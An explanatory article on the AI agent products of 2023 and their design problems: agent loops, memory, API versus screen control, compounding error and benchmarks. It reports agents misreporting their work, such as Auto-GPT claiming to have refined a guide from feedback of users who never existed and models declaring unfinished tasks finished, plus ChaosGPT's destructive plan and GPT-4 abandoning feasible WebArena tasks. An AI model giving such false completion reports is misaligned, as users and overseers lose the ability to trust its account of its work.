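# AI agents that act on users' behalf: the products of 2023 and the design problems they raised

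## What the agent companies of 2023 set out to build

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal the user has set. For example, a working agent can change a flight for the user, while a chatbot can explain how to do it.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and a rush to build agents followed. In a Reuters article carried by Carrier Management, newsletter writer Matt Schlicht estimated that by July at least 100 serious projects were trying to turn agents into a business. Some had hundreds of millions of dollars behind them, and others consisted of a few files of free code. What people could actually use by December was quite different from what the projects had offered to do.

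### From text to action

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can predict which words are likely to come next. If it receives the start of a conversation, it produces a continuation, and a chatbot needs little more than that. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced a way to connect the chatbot to other companies' services, OpenAI conceded that the only thing a language model can do by itself is "emit text". That text may contain good instructions, but something else has to carry them out.

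The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that sends it prompts, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. A tool is anything the model can call through the scaffold, whether to act or to fetch information. Examples include a search engine, a calendar, a payment form or a program that the model runs.

Flo Crivello, founder of the startup Lindy, described a simple scheduling task in a March 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Assistant Revolution with Flo Crivello of Lindy.AI*. If a user wanted half an hour with a colleague the next day, Lindy's software would look up free times in Google Calendar, send them to the colleague through Gmail and, after getting a reply, enter the meeting in the calendar. The task takes two tools and at least three steps. A step is one round of the agent's loop, in which the model reads the situation, picks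 an action and sees the result. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to finish, failure or stop.

By 2023, Siri and Alexa had been available for about a decade, but they mostly handled a fixed set of requests. Engineers wrote code for each kind of request, such as setting a timer or playing a song, and the assistant matched what the user said to the right code. In February 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called that whole generation of assistants "dumb as a rock", including his own company's Cortana. This was a little harsh, and Nadella was selling a replacement. Carrier Management noted that Google's Duplex could already phone a restaurant and book a table, though someone at Google still had to choose that task in advance. An agent's model chooses each action based on what has happened so far, rather than following a sequence written beforehand.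 Users can therefore ask for things the builders never planned for, but the software can also fail in ways the builders didn't expect.

Take a business trip. A sales manager in Boston types a single instruction: get me to Chicago for Tuesday's client meeting and home on Wednesday evening, spend at most $500 on flights, use the company card, and file the expenses. An agent with access to her calendar, her email, a travel site and the company's expense software might need twelve steps:

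1. Read the time and place of the meeting in the calendar.
2. Search for flights on those dates.
3. Pick a return flight, say at $420.
4. Open the booking page.
5. Enter the traveller's details.
6. Enter the company card.
7. Confirm the purchase.
8. Put the flights in the calendar.
9. Find the receipt in the email inbox.
10. Open a new expense report.
11. Enter $420, the date and the purpose, and attach the receipt.
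12. Submit the report.

These twelve steps make up one run. An agent that clicks through web pages would need many more, since each field of a booking form can require a separate step.

The trip is a composite of things the companies said agents would do. OpenAI named booking flights as a use for plugins, and Crivello included "book travel" in his list of Lindy's duties. The founders of Inflection AI, another startup, described an assistant that could secure flight credit and a hotel after a delay. The paperwork resembles a demonstration in Adept (2023), in which the company's software opened invoices attached to emails and copied the invoice number and total into a company's accounts program. The company card resembles a plan that Div Garg, the head of the startup MultiOn, described to PhocusWire in 2024. The user would put perhaps $1,000 into a wallet for the agent and confirm each transaction.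 MultiOn was still testing the idea internally.

### Personal assistants

The most popular promise was a general helper for everyday and office errands. ChatGPT plugins were a cautious version of it. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and the model could call them during a conversation. Expedia and KAYAK built two of the first, both for travel, and OpenTable and Instacart were also early partners. OpenAI added its own web browser, which could fetch pages but not submit forms, so the model could use it to find a flight but not to buy one. When OpenAI announced the plugins and browser on 23 March 2023, it gave access to a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers from a waiting list.

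Lindy, which appeared in the same month, was meant to do much more. Crivello described software that would run a user's calendar and email, send contracts, look for customers and recruit staff, and said it was "basically replacing an executive assistant for a lot of people". In the demonstration, Crivello had it find ten software engineers in San Francisco and draft recruiting emails to them, but cancelled before any were sent. Crivello also showed a feature that gave a briefing before every meeting, and said it was a prototype. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, told listeners that the product was in "very limited beta" (a trial version for selected users) and that Crivello had raised $50 million. Six months later, Founders Forum's *FF Rising Stars* (2023) described Lindy more modestly, as a helper with calendars, email and meeting notes, from a company of 21 people.

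Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had told reporters that their company, Inflection, would pioneer a new way for people to interact with computers. Many took this to mean a digital assistant that carries out tasks. In May 2023 Inflection instead launched Pi, a free, friendly chatbot that could only hold conversations. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, reported that Suleyman's ultimate goal was still an assistant that performs tasks, a personal "Chief of Staff", but that he placed it in a second phase "a little bit further down the line".

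Investors seemed willing to wait. On 29 June Inflection AI (2023) announced $1.3 billion of new funding from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, which brought its total to $1.525 billion. Much of the announcement was about a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips for training larger models. The product it described was still Pi, a "kind and supportive companion".

Two smaller companies focused on the web browser, reasoning that an agent able to use websites can do most of what a person does online. One was MultiOn, which Garg told Reuters might grow into something like Jarvis, the artificial butler in the Iron Man films. In July 2023 its agent could order a burger through the delivery service DoorDash. Later that year, the company's videos of flight bookings and dinner reservations spread widely, according to the startup newsletter Cerebral Valley.

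MultiOn made a first limited release as a browser extension in January 2023, and by November more than 30,000 people were on the waiting list for the next release. These figures come from *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (Krishnan, 2024), a friendly article, since Amazon was an investor. Omar Shaya, who started the company with Garg, said they were going slowly because software that takes actions calls for more care over safety and privacy than software that only produces text.

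The other browser company was HyperWrite, until then known for a writing aid. In the spring its chief executive, Matt Shumer, showed VentureBeat an agent that opened the Domino's Pizza website, looked up an address and began an order. The demonstration stopped before the agent had to enter a credit card number, and Shumer said that at first only selected test users would be able to have it do so. A very early version that could send an email or order food followed in late June. Product Hunt's *Personal Assistant by HyperWrite* (2023) records the launch of the product, Personal Assistant, on 3 August, with the promise that it could "do anything a human can do online".

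A day earlier, Shumer had announced Agent-1, a new model to power the assistant, and said it was far ahead of anything else in existence. The Decoder pointed out that the only evidence was one short video. HyperWrite also claimed to have the first AI agent that could operate a browser. That seems wrong, because Adept had shown one almost a year before.

### Adept and the office worker's software

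Adept wanted to automate the clicking and typing that people do inside business programs. David Luan, a former head of engineering at OpenAI, ran the company. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) describes the goal as a system able to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". ACT-1 was a model that observed a web page through a Chrome browser extension and could click, type and scroll. In one video, a user typed a sentence and the model carried out a task that would ordinarily take ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. In others, it worked on a spreadsheet or moved between programs. Adept disclosed that it had sped the videos up.

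Adept began in 2022 with $65 million, mostly from the venture firm Greylock and some individual investors, according to Import AI (2022). In March 2023 it raised another $350 million, for a total of $415 million. SiliconANGLE's *Adept, creator of an AI assistant that automates software tasks, raises $350M* (2023) reported that the new money was partly meant to help the company launch its first product. Adept had a prototype, but ACT-1 was still known mainly from its videos, and in August The Decoder remarked that little had come from the company since, apart from the funding news.

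On 9 November Adept opened Workflows, a tool running on its newer ACT-2 model, to the public, admitting new users gradually. In the ACT-1 videos, a user stated a wish and the software worked out the rest. In Workflows, the user instead set up a particular routine in advance as a series of actions such as "click" and "type", tested it, and then watched the software repeat it. Adept expected higher-level instructions to come "in the future". It warned that Workflows often needed careful prompting and worked better on some websites than others. Adept gave its first paying business customers more help and reported reliability above 95% on the routines it had set up with them.

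This would cover the last few steps of the business trip rather well, because an expense report is the same form every time. Finding a flight is less routine, since it has to suit the particular meeting, budget and traveller.

### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and goals without limits

The agents that anyone could try in the spring of 2023 came from people working outside the large laboratories and well-funded startups. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh company with roots in video-game software, released Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Three days later Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who was new to GitHub, released BabyAGI. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* soon called autonomous agents the next "killer app" of AI.

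Both programs removed the need for a person to write each prompt. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* contrasted them with ChatGPT, whose user types a prompt, reads the answer and types another. Auto-GPT took a goal from its user and then generated its own next prompts. Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, called it an experiment that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", but cautioned in the same text that the latest version of the code might often be broken.

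Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traced BabyAGI to Nakajima, who had noticed people using ChatGPT as a pretend co-founder for new businesses and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company. Nakajima's original program did not carry out its own proposals, but other developers soon wrote versions that acted on the internet. Enthusiasts then posted accounts of their own experiments, usually the successful ones, with agents that prospected for customers, prepared for podcasts or debugged software.

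The code was free, but every call to OpenAI's model cost money, and a program that keeps prompting itself makes many calls. Users therefore had to accept an open-ended bill, and they had to be comfortable installing the software and running it from a command line.

Even an agent with an unlimited goal had limited abilities. An anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to be destructive and power-hungry. It produced a five-step plan that started with the destruction of humanity. According to Carrier Management, it then got stuck collecting information about deadly weapons and planning Twitter posts.

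### Coding agents, and kits for building your own

Imbue, by contrast, promised the public nothing for the time being. The company, formerly called Generally Intelligent, raised $200 million in 2023 at a valuation of more than $1 billion. It trained its own large models and used them for agents that helped its engineers write software. Imbue said it started there because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so the engineers could tell whether a change to the model had made the agent better. A trip booking is harder to judge quickly, because a flight can be cheap and correctly paid for but still wrong for the traveller.

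The company saw the coding agents as a way to learn how to make agents reliable in general, and had no plan to turn them into a product. It hoped eventually to let anyone build their own agents. It was also franker than most about current AI systems, which it called "very limited in their ability to complete even simple tasks" for their users. Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, gave Reuters the example of scheduling a meeting with several important clients. The software has to learn everyone's preferences and resolve conflicts tactfully.

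The idea of letting customers build the agent caught on elsewhere before the end of the year. In November, Crivello's *Announcing a New Way to Create AI Employees* led with a platform on which customers would assemble a team of "AI employees", where Lindy had previously led with one assistant for busy professionals. Cerebral Valley, in an interview that looked ahead to 2024, described the new Lindy as opening up after months in private beta. The developers of Richards's project also came to present AutoGPT, by then without the hyphen, as a "go-to toolkit" for people who wanted to build and test agents. A toolkit is easier to deliver than an assistant, because customers decide what the agent is for and find out for themselves whether it can do it.

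### The distance between a demonstration and a product

Funding is a poor guide to which of these companies had a working agent. Inflection raised $1.525 billion, Adept $415 million, Imbue $200 million and Lindy $50 million, or about $2.2 billion in total. Roughly 70% of that went to Inflection, whose only product could not take actions, and another 9% to Imbue, which had nothing for outsiders to use. Investors were paying for research teams and computing power, based on a guess about the next few years.

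Demonstrations are not a much better guide. A demonstration is one run, and the presenter usually chooses the run, the website and the moment to stop. HyperWrite's stopped before the payment and Crivello's before the emails went out. Stopping there was sensible, but it left out the first steps at which an error would have done harm. A video of the business trip that stopped at the equivalent point would end at step 6, leaving out the purchase and all of the paperwork.

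Eight developers of AI agents told Reuters in July 2023 that current agents were proofs of concept that often froze or suggested something senseless. They added that an agent with full access to a computer or payment details might wipe a drive or buy the wrong thing. Five developers, including Qiu, still expected that agents able to reliably handle multi-step tasks in narrow fields such as coding and marketing would reach the market within a year.

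Labenz had been even more hopeful, predicting in the spring that agents would start to work by the end of 2023. In January 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, he admitted that this had "obviously" not quite happened. He said that for most of the past year, getting through a website to the checkout and completing a purchase had been "a huge challenge for most products". MultiOn, one of the products he rated highly, was still in private beta.

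In the spring of 2023, a reporter tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware. In the best Auto-GPT session, the reporter asked it to design a three-page website for an invented company, Geek-in-Chief Designs, save the pages as files and stop. One page was to be a privacy policy stating that the company neither collects nor sells user data. The job took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. Auto-GPT produced the three files, so the run could loosely be called a success. But the home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist, and the privacy policy stated that the company might collect several types of personal information, including names, addresses and browsing behaviour.

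The reporter conceded that the brief had lacked detail. A human designer would have asked questions, but Auto-GPT could ask only for permission to take its next step. The lack of detail does not explain the privacy policy, though, because the reporter had specified exactly what that page should say.

BabyAGI did worse when the reporter asked it for five short guides to Windows 11. It wrote the first guide, replaced its task list, wrote a new first guide and replaced the list again, until the reporter shut it down. After a couple of weeks with the two programs, the reporter had not found "a single practical use case" that either program handled well.

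This was one person's trial of software only weeks old, so it cannot show how often such agents failed. But it revealed a kind of failure that a short video would hide, because the programs' progress messages were reassuring. While writing another Windows guide, Auto-GPT proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users. The reporter, curious to see how it would do this, gave permission. About ten seconds later, the program said it had refined the guide based on the users' feedback, although there had been no users and the text had barely changed.

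## Choosing how the agent sees and acts on software

Nearly all the agents of 2023 ran a version of the same loop. The scaffold gave the model a prompt containing the user's goal and a list of tools, carried out the action specified in the model's output, added the result to the prompt and called the model again. The loop repeated until the model's output marked the task as finished or somebody stopped it.

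The designer still has to decide what the model sees on each pass and what kinds of action it can take. For the business trip, the designer must choose how much of the earlier work to keep in the prompt, and whether the agent sends requests straight to the travel company's computers or clicks through the website as the sales manager would.

### The loop in its published form

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the loop that Auto-GPT later adapted, in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and acting. Until then, researchers had mostly studied models that did only one or the other.

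At step t the model has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far. It chooses the next action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text, and calls an action from L a "thought". A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context and can influence what the model does next. For instance, before searching for flights, the model might write that the meeting starts at two, so the plane has to land by noon.

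Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM, a large Google model, with three commands for using Wikipedia. One fetched the first five sentences of an article, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submitted an answer. The prompt also included six human-written worked examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one article, and three for Fever, a set of claims to check.

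Adding thoughts raised PaLM's accuracy only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA and from 58.9% to 60.9% on Fever. Reasoning without access to Wikipedia did slightly better on HotpotQA (29.4%) and worse on Fever (56.3%). The methods differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made. In a sample of 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common failure was faulty reasoning, at 47%, which included repeating the same thought and action.

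ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that this success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the new task, not on the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could worsen the model's performance. If this is right, it is a problem for a general assistant, because its users will ask for errands unlike anything in the prompt.

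### Auto-GPT's reply format

Auto-GPT's prompt had no worked example of a finished task. Weng (2023), in a survey of agent designs, reproduced the text. It began with the agent's name, role and goals, which GPT-4 could draft from a single wish. In Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a request for a vegan chocolate recipe produces an agent called RecipeGPT with its own list of sub-goals. The prompt went on to list constraints, including "No user assistance", and twenty commands. It ended by requiring a reply in JSON, a text layout that ordinary programs can read. For the business trip, a reply might look like this:

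```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need flights from Boston to Chicago.",
    "reasoning": "The fare decides what else fits the budget.",
    "plan": "- compare fares\n- choose one under $500\n- book it",
    "criticism": "I should check arrival times as well as prices.",
    "speak": "I am looking for flights to Chicago."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "Boston to Chicago flights Tuesday"}
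  }
}
```

The scaffold read the command, ran it and added the result to the next prompt. Weng noted that much of Auto-GPT's code only parsed the model's replies, because models sometimes got the format wrong.

The command list limited what the agent could do. Auto-GPT could search Google, search a web page for the answer to a question, read and write files, run Python programs and send a tweet. It had no command for filling in a form or paying, so it could look for a flight but not buy one unless it wrote its own program to do so. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, which Chen wrote for the venture firm Sequoia after reading the code, found that letting agents write and run code got them stuck more often than it produced anything that worked. Chen still thought that agents would eventually have to write their own code, which would require much better models, because nobody could list in advance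 everything a person does online.

The order of the fields also matters. The model wrote "speak", the message for the user, before the scaffold had run the command, so the message described what the model expected to do or assumed it had done. Nothing in the format required the message to reflect an actual result. This probably helps explain the imaginary user testing that Tom's Hardware encountered.

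### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI put a list of tasks at the centre of the loop. According to Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, the program was 140 lines long, of which 105 were code. It had three main functions, each of which called OpenAI's model with a different prompt:

1. The execution function took the first task on the list and returned the model's answer as text, which the program then stored.
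2. The task-creation function gave the model the objective, the last result and the current list, and asked for new tasks.
3. The prioritisation function had the model put the list in a new order.

The program then started again with the new first task, in an endless loop. Each task required at least three calls to the model, so twelve tasks would need at least 36, and by then the list would probably have grown.

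The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, said the program could "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given the task "find a return flight under $500", it would write a paragraph about a flight, quite possibly with an invented fare, and the next tasks would build on that fare. The model also kept rewriting the task list, so a finished task could come back, much as the first Windows guide did for the Tom's Hardware reporter.

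### What the agent remembers

A model has no memory between calls, so it can use earlier steps only if the scaffold includes them in the prompt. There is also a limit on the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. According to the documentation of AgentGPT, another agent program of the time, the limit was about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agents tended to forget their earlier actions after a few loops.

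If the standing instructions take 1,000 tokens and each step adds 700 for the reply and its result, an 8,000-token context is full after ten steps (1,000 + 10 × 700 = 8,000). At step 11 of the business trip task, the agent has to enter the trip's purpose in the expense report, but the scaffold has had to cut step 1, where the agent read about the meeting.

Auto-GPT dealt with this by combining summaries with a search of stored text. Grootendorst explains that after each step the program turned the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It saved the embeddings in a vector database, which can quickly find the stored passages closest to a new one. GPT-4 then summarized what the program had retrieved. This summary, which on the first pass was just "I was created", went into the next prompt.

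A summary leaves things out, and any mistake in it becomes the agent's only record of what happened. Lookup by similarity can go wrong in another way. One common measure multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Say the agent looks up "fare for the expense report", with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). An early note, "found a return fare of $395", has (0.6, 0.8), and the later "paid $420 for flights" has (0.96, 0.28). The scores are:

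- early note: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- payment: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94

The program retrieves the early note, and the agent claims $395. Both passages are about the fare, and the measure doesn't account for which one is still true.

Auto-GPT's developers soon removed the external databases. A note by Weaviate, which makes one of them, dates the removal to June 2023. The project's documentation page *Memory* explains that changes to the memory system had made the databases incompatible, and gives a plain file as the usual default. Chen had already remarked that a plain file worked fine. A run of a few dozen steps produces little text compared with what a database can hold, and the agent was short of room in its prompt rather than storage.

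Lindy found a better use for similarity search. In Chroma's *Flo Crivello on Building Lindy.AI* (2024), Crivello explained that Lindy stored proposed actions as examples once a user had approved or corrected them. When a similar request came in, the scaffold found the closest examples and added them to the prompt. Crivello called this by far the most effective method they had found. Chroma sells a vector database, so it had an interest in that answer. But the claim fits with *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, which found that models do best with examples close to the task.

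### Programming interfaces and screens

A programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that one program can send to another. The agent names a function, such as a flight search, and supplies its arguments, such as the airports and dates. The other program returns labelled data. ChatGPT's plugins and Lindy's connections to Gmail and Google Calendar worked this way.

Adept's ACT-1 model instead operated software through the screen. It received a simplified version of the visible part of a web page, which Adept called a custom "rendering" and designed to work across different sites. The model then chose a button, field or link to click or type into. This approach depends on a usable description of the page. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a page's underlying code, which many earlier agents relied on, is not always readily available.

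ACT-2 worked from the pixels of the screen and output coordinates and keystrokes. Adept's example of what this made possible was Bing Maps, which draws its map as a single picture with no separate elements for a program to select. The company also avoided building hundreds of integrations and managing users' passwords.

Users could script part of a workflow and leave the rest to the model. Adept's *Tips for the Advanced Editor* describes a small scripting language in which a user could write `click("The topmost 10-Q")` to open a company's latest quarterly report. The script fixed the order of the actions, and the model only had to find the right spot on the screen. 4o4 AI, summarising a 2024 post by Adept, describes another command, `act()`, which took an instruction in ordinary language and let the model plan the steps. A user could mix the two, giving up some reliability for more flexibility.

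### The business trip both ways

Through programming interfaces, the trip might take five calls. The dates are a Tuesday and a Wednesday in October 2023.

1. `get_events("2023-10-17")` returns a client meeting in Chicago at 14:00. If the calendar uses Boston time and the model assumes Chicago time, the meeting really starts an hour earlier than the agent thinks.
2. `search_flights("BOS", "CHI", "2023-10-17", "2023-10-18", max_price=500)` returns a list of offers, including F7 at $420. An airline that doesn't supply fares to this service will be missing, and the agent cannot tell.
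3. `book_flight("F7", card="company")` returns a booking reference, a receipt and the amount charged, or an error if the offer has expired. If the service allows searches but not purchases, the agent can get no further.
4. `create_event("Flights to and from Chicago")` puts the journey in the calendar. If the reply gets lost and the agent repeats the call, the calendar may show the flights twice.
5. `create_expense(amount=420, purpose="client meeting", receipt="F7.pdf")` submits the report. The expense software will reject an empty field but accept a wrong amount.

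On the screen, the agent has to get through the travel site first:

1. It clicks at (412, 236), on the "From" field, and types "Boston". A list of airports drops down. If the list loads slowly, the next click may land on whatever is underneath.
2. It opens the date picker, which shows October and November side by side, and clicks on a 17. The site accepts either month.
3. It runs the search, scrolls down and clicks on the $420 flight. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the list down, the click selects the flight above.
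4. It goes past offers of seats, bags and insurance. One box is already ticked, and the price rises to $448.
5. It types in the card details and clicks "Confirm purchase". If the scaffold takes the next screenshot too soon, the button looks as if nobody has pressed it, and a second click may buy a second ticket.

The agent still has to use the calendar, the inbox and the expense software, each with its own layout. The whole trip could easily take 40 steps. At three seconds a step, that is two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the five calls.

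The calls are also easier to check. A few lines of ordinary code can compare `amount=420` with the $500 limit before anything happens, whereas checking a click at (412, 236) requires information about what was on the screen at that moment. A person watching, such as the sales manager, may find a cursor moving around a familiar website easier to follow than a log of function calls. Neither method guarantees that the agent will make the right choice. Weng describes an experiment by Karpas and colleagues in which a language model had a working calculator but did not reliably pick the right numbers out of word problems.

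The main argument for having an agent work through the screen is that, with a browser, it can at least try any site its user can open, including sites that have never offered an API. It can also work in a browser where the user has already logged in. Chen described agents that requested a tweet, got an "unauthorized" error and did not realise that logging in might help.

Changes to a service affect API calls and screen-based control differently. If a travel company renames a function in its API, the old call usually fails at once with an error message. If it moves a button on its website, a script with fixed coordinates will click on the wrong thing. A model that looks at the screen each time can often find the button again, and Adept was counting on this. The model still has to handle small variations between sites. Amazon AGI Lab's *What makes browser use hard for AI Agents?* asks that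 an agent perform a requested click correctly every time and do nothing else. *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, which describes training agents in practice environments, lists calendar controls among the components that are inconsistent. In these environments, agents repeat such small tasks thousands of times while the timing, network conditions and page layout vary.

### Computer-use models and shared connections

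By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered developers models that could operate a screen, a method they call computer use. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop similar to Yao and colleagues' ReAct. The developer's program sends the task, runs the actions that the model returns, sends back a new screenshot and repeats until the model requests no more actions. In Google's *Computer use*, the newer Gemini models also return a reason for each action, similar to a ReAct thought. The models can now return several actions at once, so clicking on a field and typing a city takes only one call.

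Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude models 17 screen tools, including a screenshot, a left click and a zoom, but for tasks that stay within web pages, Anthropic recommends a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself. ACT-1's approach therefore remains in use alongside ACT-2's.

Connecting agents to programming interfaces has become much easier since 2023, when an agent company generally had to build its own link to each service. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links, as open source (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools. Linking ten agents to fifty services separately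 would take 500 connections, whereas a shared standard requires only fifty servers and ten agents that support it.

TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI* notes that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees the protocol. Under the July 2026 version, every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so a busy service can send it to any of its machines. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. The foundation did not give the January figure, and one request can produce several calls, but the growth is hard to dispute. Claude's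 own directory listed just over 950 servers, which covered a lot of office software but only a tiny part of the web.

### Agents that write code

Code-writing agents of the kind Chen had hoped for now exist. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues), a 2026 system from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, gives the model a command line and lets it control the browser by writing programs. One short program can fill in both airports and both dates, run the flight search and print every fare, which would take a clicking agent a dozen steps or more. GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% on a benchmark of long web tasks with this method and 33.5% without it.

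Webwright's scaffold is only about 1,000 lines long. Long runs still outgrow the context, so the scaffold replaces the history with a summary every 20 steps. But the programs and logs stay in files that the agent can reopen, so it may still be able to look up the exact fare if the summary omits it.

An agent can also reuse the finished script. Working out a task with GPT-5.4 cost $2.37 on average, and later runs of the script should be much cheaper, which suits routine work such as the expense report. But scripts go out of date and may fail without an error message. Lu and colleagues expect agents to check scripts before reusing them, and to go back to clicking and typing where a site is unfamiliar, unstable or can't be operated through code. A program can also take several wrong actions before the model checks the page again. In a code sample for its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI tells the model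 to check the screen after each short group of actions.

Lu and colleagues also found that the model often reported that it had finished when it had not. Their scaffold now accepts a completion report only after the agent has run its final script in a fresh folder, saved logs and screenshots, and judged the outcome a success. This works well for a search, but if the agent already bought a ticket while developing the script, the final run may buy another.

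## Testing whether the agent finishes the job

An agent's report that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has, so the designer needs to check the outcome separately. The designer also needs to run each test several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly. This rate can be low for a long task even if the agent seldom gets any single step wrong.

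### Compounding error

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, however the others went. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and the chance of finishing the task is

P(success) = pⁿ

Compounding error is the fall in an agent's chance of finishing a task as the number of steps grows. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of 20-step tasks, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%.

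The business trip took five calls through programming interfaces, twelve steps in the original list and perhaps 40 on the screen:

| Steps in the task | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |

The formula also gives the success rate p that an agent needs on each step to finish a proportion P of n-step runs, which is p = P^(1/n). Finishing 95% of 20-step runs therefore requires a per-step success rate of 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.9974, or about one mistake in 390 steps. A short demonstration cannot show that an agent is this reliable. An agent that is right on 95% of steps will get through a four-step video 81% of the time, and the presenter can film it again if it fails.

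The steps in a real task are neither equally hard nor independent. If eleven of twelve steps each work 99.9% of the time and picking the right date works 60% of the time, the run succeeds about 59% of the time, and improving the other eleven would hardly help.

Mistakes also tend to cluster in the same runs. If the travel site is malfunctioning, or the agent has misread the time of the meeting, several steps go wrong together. An agent that makes no mistakes in 90% of its runs and gets half the steps wrong in the rest is right on 95% of steps overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but it finishes 90% of its runs, not the 36% the formula predicts. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will also finish more often than predicted, because the formula treats every error as fatal. The formula explains why long tasks are hard, but designers still need to test the whole task, not just multiply step success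 rates.

### Success rates the companies reported

The Auto-GPT team put its agent's success rate at roughly 60% on its standard tasks in 2023. In a GitHub note that September, the developers said they used an average because the agent might behave differently from one try to the next. Most of their tasks also had a time limit, so a capable but slow agent could fail.

The note's rule of thumb was that once an agent succeeded on a task between 30% and 80% of the time, getting it above 95% was "probably a matter of minor prompt optimization". That seems optimistic. On a twelve-step task, a 60% success rate means the agent is right on about 95.8% of steps, and a 95% success rate means 99.6%, so the developers would have to remove about nine out of every ten mistakes. A better prompt might do that if a single misunderstanding caused most of the failures, but not if they had many causes.

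Adept claimed more than 95% reliability on business customers' workflows but did not say how many runs or tasks it had tested or what it counted as reliable. If 95% of complete runs succeeded, each action in a 20-step workflow had to succeed 99.74% of the time. If the figure instead referred to single actions, the same workflow would finish about a third of the time.

The first reading is more natural, since customers notice whether the routine worked. It is also believable, because Adept was repeating fixed routines on sites it had prepared for. But the figure doesn't show how well its software would handle an open-ended request on an unfamiliar website.

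### WebArena and GAIA

Two academic benchmarks from 2023, sets of tasks on which anyone can test an agent, gave a much less flattering picture. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a program for managing a shop's website. Because they ran the sites themselves, they could reset them to the same state before each run, and an agent could place an order without spending money.

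WebArena tested agents on 812 tasks, such as deleting a particular user's reviews or posting a question in the right forum. For tasks that required a change to a website, a program checked the resulting page or database rather than comparing the agent's clicks with a model answer, so any sequence of actions that produced the right result counted.

The best agent, running on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried 170 of them and completed 78.24%, averaging just under two minutes per task.

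Some of the tasks were impossible by design, so Zhou and colleagues at first told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but reduced the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 78% to 44%. Similarly, the trip assistant might be too quick to report that there are no flights under $500 if given this instruction, but without it might book something unsuitable when no such flights exist.

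Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on similar ones. Zhou and colleagues had written the tasks from templates, changing a name or a place each time. GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates they analysed.

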